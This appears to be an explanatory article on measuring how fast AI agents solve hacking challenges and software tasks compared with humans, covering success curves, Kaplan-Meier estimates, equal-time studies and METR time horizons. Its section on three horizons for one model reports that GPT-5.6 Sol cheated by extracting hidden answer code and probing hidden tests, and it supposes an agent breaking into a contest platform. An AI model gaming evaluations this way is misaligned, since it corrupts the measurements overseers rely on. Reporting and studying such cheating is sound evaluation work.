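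At NeuroGrid, 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand, lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. This difference in speed may partly reflect which teams were counted, because solve times leave out teams that never solved a challenge, and those made up a larger share of the human teams.

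AI teams had their largest speed advantage in the top 5%, where Hack The Box found they were about 4.1 times faster than human teams. If it selected the top 5% of each group, that result depends on only about six AI teams and 48 human teams. Hack The Box also doesn't define in its briefing when the clock for each challenge starts, so the ratio could include differences in when teams chose to attempt it.

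The difference in group size matters for the final scores too. The best human team beat the best AI team by 36 challenges to 32, but there were eight times as many active human teams. Even if the two groups had been equally skilled, the larger one would have been more likely to contain the best team. Group size doesn't fully explain the result, since there were three challenges that no AI team solved.

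### Agents on human teams

By 2026, many of the strongest human teams were using agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, released in August, covers the company's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual contest for companies' security teams. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had at least one designated agent account. Across the event, 54 teams had 93 such accounts, but only 46 were active.

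Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, so these figures don't show that agents caused the high rankings. The figures still make it harder to use the leading teams as a human standard. Teams without a designated account may also have used AI, as players did in the contests that Tang and colleagues and Kearns and colleagues studied.

This contest's median solve time, measured from the start of the contest, fell from 26.1 hours in 2024 to 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause but cannot isolate its effect. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, but Help Net Security cautions that changes in the contest's design also affect that count.

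Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags in 2026, so their submissions can explain very little of that year's earlier median. Even if all of them had arrived in the first half of the solves, excluding them would move the median only to the point where 52% of all flags had arrived. Any large effect of AI on the median would have to come from flags that people found using AI and submitted themselves, which the account data don't identify.

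## Can speed be compared without adding up solve times?

Evaluators have to decide how much time to count for a failure only if they want a single total for each competitor. They can avoid this by plotting how many challenges each side has solved over time, or by giving both sides the same working time and comparing what they found. They can also use the time humans take to measure how hard a task is, and ignore how long the agent took.

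### The share solved by each moment

To draw a success curve, an evaluator measures time from the start of each run. The curve's height at t minutes is the share of all runs that succeeded within t minutes. A failed run counts toward the total but never raises the curve, so the evaluator doesn't have to assign it a time.

In the earlier example with ten challenges, agent A's curve jumps to 40% at minute 10 and stays there, while agent B's jumps to 70% at minute 45. A is ahead between those two moments and B is ahead afterwards. A penalty factor weighs A's early lead against B's extra flags and names one winner, but the curve shows both. (The area above the curve, up to the time limit, is the restricted mean time.)

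The curve is easy to draw when every run has the same time limit, but human records rarely meet that condition. A team that opens a challenge 40 minutes before the end of a 48-hour contest has only 40 minutes to solve it. If the team fails, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with more time.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, handles such records. At each moment when someone solves the challenge, it divides the number of solvers by the number of competitors still working just before. The estimated share still unsolved at time t is the product of one factor for each of those moments:

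share unsolved at t = product of (1 − number solving / number still working)

Suppose ten teams open a challenge, and two solve it after 20 minutes of work. Four others open it late and have worked for only 40 minutes when the contest ends. The remaining four have more time, and one of them solves it after 60 minutes. The first factor is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and the second is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Their product is 0.6, so an estimated 40% of teams would solve the challenge within an hour.

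Counting the four late teams as failures would give 30%, because three of the ten teams solved it. Dropping them would give 50%, or three out of six. The estimator counts the late teams for as long as there is data on them, then removes them. If no team leaves early, the result equals the simple share of teams that solved it.

Like other methods for censored times, the estimator assumes that the teams that stopped would have done about as well as those that continued. A team that gives up because it is stuck doesn't fit this assumption, so it should stay in the count as unsolved, and so should an agent that quits before its limit. Scoreboards don't show when or why a team stopped.

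### An order that changes twice

*RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) plots success curves for seven agents. Its 90 tasks are simulated puzzles in which a robot has to, for example, untie a knot or guide a part through a narrow gap. The agent controls the robot by writing code. In the "Privileged" version of each task, the agent can read the exact state of the simulation and reset it. In the "Standard" version, it has cameras and other sensors and gets only one attempt.

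Each agent ran every task three times in each version, so each curve covers 270 runs. The time limit was 190 minutes for nearly every task. The table shows the share of runs that each of two agents solved.

| Agent and version | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Privileged | 5.6% | 46.3% | 68.2% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Privileged | 1.5% | 39.3% | 74.1% | 80.7% |
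| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 2.6% | 16.7% | 29.3% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Standard | 0% | 10.7% | 23.7% | 29.3% |

In the Privileged version, Astra had solved the most up to minute 77, Opus from minute 80 to minute 160, and Astra again from minute 163. An average that counts each failed attempt as the full time budget would hide both changes of lead. With a 180-minute budget, the published points on the curves imply averages of about 86 minutes for Astra and 88 for Opus, which is practically a tie.

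A ten-minute difference in the time limit can change which agent comes out ahead. In the Standard version, Gemini 4 Argon solved 83 runs and Opus 79, but seven of Gemini's solutions came after minute 180. With a three-hour limit, Opus would have led 79 to 76.

Comparing only the times of successful runs would be much more misleading here. Astra solved 115 Standard runs and Kimi 3.1 Pro solved 19. After one hour, Astra had solved 45 and Kimi nine. Kimi would still look faster, because its typical successful run took 60 minutes and Astra's took 75.

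Exactly when the curves cross depends on how Wang and colleagues set the clock. It starts after the agent's software is installed, which took a median of 9 minutes for Astra and 13 for Opus in their successful runs. In the Privileged version, the clock stops when the agent last saves its winning solution, even if an earlier version worked. Using the first recorded success instead would raise Astra's one-hour figure from 46.3% to 51.1%.

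A success curve shows how likely an agent is to have solved a challenge from this set by a given time. Each run is timed separately, so the curve applies to an operator who runs one copy of the agent per challenge, not to one who has a single copy work through them in turn. It doesn't show what would happen if runs continued past the time limit.

### Agents that watch the clock

Wang and colleagues warn that their agents paced themselves for the full time limit, as Opus 5.5 did in Cole and colleagues' engineering tests. Astra, which had scored 46.3% at one hour, might therefore have scored differently with a one-hour limit.

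In one Standard run, Astra had to separate two hooked pieces. It spent 30 minutes studying camera images and planning before it moved the robot, then solved the task at minute 50. In another run on the same task, it started moving the robot after seven minutes and was still stuck when time ran out. At the same pace, the first run would have failed under a 30-minute limit, but nobody knows whether Astra would have planned faster with less time.

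The agents also handled the deadline differently. In 56% of its failed runs, Opus gave up because it judged that time was running out, in one case with about 28 minutes left. Astra used its whole budget in 82% of its failed runs. After minute 160, Opus solved no more Privileged runs while Astra solved 14, so part of the final gap may come from how each agent handles a deadline rather than from what it could have solved.

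The remedy is to run the agents separately under each limit, as *TML-Bench* does with its three limits for data-science tasks. With ten models, four competitions and five successful runs per setting, one limit requires at least 200 runs and three require at least 600. The tasks are small enough that running the full set added only about $10 in costs. But RoboARC already needs about 1,600 hours of running time per agent, and separate runs with limits of 15 minutes, one hour and two hours could roughly double that.

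Using separate runs for each time limit also adds noise. A curve drawn from one set of runs can never fall, but in 17 of the 40 combinations of model and competition in *TML-Bench*, the median result got worse at some point as the limit rose. If the medians at the three limits had come in random order, only about seven combinations would have avoided this, but 23 did. Extra time therefore helped overall, but five runs per limit were too few to show this reliably for each model.

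Two other choices make the benchmark's results harder to interpret. The instructions changed with the time limit, and the 1,200-second version steered agents towards XGBoost, a popular machine-learning tool, so extra time was not the only difference. The medians also cover only successful runs, so a reader has to check each model's success rate separately.

### The same working time for both sides

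If people and agents have the same amount of working time, evaluators can compare what each side found without using solve times. Time that either side spends on a dead end then leaves it less time for other work, as in a live contest. RE-Bench compared people and agents over eight hours of machine-learning research, and Lin and colleagues compared them over ten hours of penetration testing.

The study's ten professionals had access to the university network for four days and could actively work for up to ten hours. The researchers ran their own agent, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours in each of two configurations, but scored only what it found in the first ten hours. Each valid vulnerability earned points based on its severity and the technical skill needed to find and exploit it.

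The best professional scored 111.4. One version of ARTEMIS, which used models from several companies, came second with 95.2. The other, which used only GPT-5, came seventh with 53.2, and the professional just below it scored 53.0. Almost any additional finding would have put that professional ahead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful significance tests.

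The first version's high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It also came second on severity alone, and third on either technical complexity or the number of valid findings. However, the lack of a penalty for invalid reports helped the GPT-5 version, because five of its 11 reports were invalid or duplicates.

Ten hours of work was also not directly comparable between the participants and ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues measured a person's active time by checking for typing within a three-minute window. Some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results, so their scans may have run while their clock was stopped. ARTEMIS's clock ran continuously, but it averaged nearly three sub-agents working at once, and used up to eight. The top-ranked professional had also studied the network extensively from outside before receiving the machine for the test.

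A limit on active hours does not account for how long a client has to wait. The professionals spread their ten hours over up to four days, while ARTEMIS could deliver its findings after ten hours. If the limit had been four days of elapsed time, an agent could have worked for 96 hours.

Cutting off the ARTEMIS record at ten hours raises the same problem as reading a success curve early, since an agent with a ten-hour limit might have planned differently. Most of the other agents stopped on their own, so their records didn't need to be cut. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, finished in under 20 minutes and still outscored two of the professionals, but its score under the equal time limit did not reflect its speed.

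This kind of comparison measures how much each side finds in a fixed number of working hours, not how long either would need to find a particular vulnerability. The ranking could change with a longer time limit. Lin and colleagues note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The human testers kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time, so ten hours may have been too short to show what they could do.

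### Human time as a measure of difficulty

An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. The time horizon doesn't measure the agent's speed, because the hour is how long people take. The agent might take three minutes or several hours on the same tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how METR estimates it. The researchers time people on a set of tasks, run each agent about eight times on every task, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

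chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

METR also reports 80% horizons, which in that paper are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the fitted curve predicts a 20% success rate on five-hour tasks.

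This calculation counts the agent's failures simply as failures, so they don't need to be assigned a time. The evaluator's limit still affects the result, because a run that it stops too early counts as a failure.

The human times still leave out failed attempts, though the agent's no longer do. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, a kind of average that very long times affect less. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the measure excludes the times of the rest. METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If researchers treated a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, the measured task lengths would rise, and the agents' horizons would generally rise too.

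The horizon also depends on whose times are used. If every human time in the formula doubles, the horizon doubles. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that gap held across a whole set of tasks, the same agent could have a horizon of one hour based on the maintainers' times and 5 to 18 hours based on the contractors' times.

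### An hour of hacking

Petrov and Volkov estimated a horizon for hacking from the Cyber Apocalypse results and report that AI could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, their chart shows a horizon of 1.3 hours when the human times come from the top 1% of teams.

Better teams should need less time for the same challenge, so it's strange for their figure to be higher. This may be because strong teams open many files at once, which starts the clock on challenges they won't reach for hours. But Petrov and Volkov cite the chart for the top 1% to support their statement about the median participant, so "about an hour" may be the 1.3 hours, rounded.

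Either way, the horizon estimate partly reflects how the agents took part. CAI stopped after three hours, and Palisade's agents were not designed for external machines. An unsolved challenge lowers the horizon just as much whether it was too hard or the agent lacked the time or means to attempt it.

The estimate also dates from early 2025, and newer models have far exceeded it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures horizons at 80% reliability, a stricter standard, and allows each run 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the report's longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours. They failed so rarely that it is hard to tell where success begins to fall, so the upper limits for both models are very uncertain.

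### Three horizons for one model

METR has reached a similar point with its software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it also found that the model often cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

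The horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's standard method, assumes that the model would not have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have, or that it doesn't matter how it got the answer. Dropping them assumes that it would have done about as well as in its honest runs. The Kaplan-Meier estimator makes a similar assumption about teams that stop early. But dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

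METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is hard to believe because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend put the model close to its rivals, but the data aren't enough to establish another number. A CTF evaluator would face the same choice if an agent got a flag by breaking into the contest platform instead of solving the challenge.

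The time horizon is useful for comparing agents with one another, or tracking progress over several years, on tasks that people have timed. It can't show whether an agent is faster than a person, because the formula doesn't include the agent's time. An agent with an 11-hour horizon would also fail half of all 11-hour tasks, so someone couldn't hand it any task of that length and rely on it to succeed. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.
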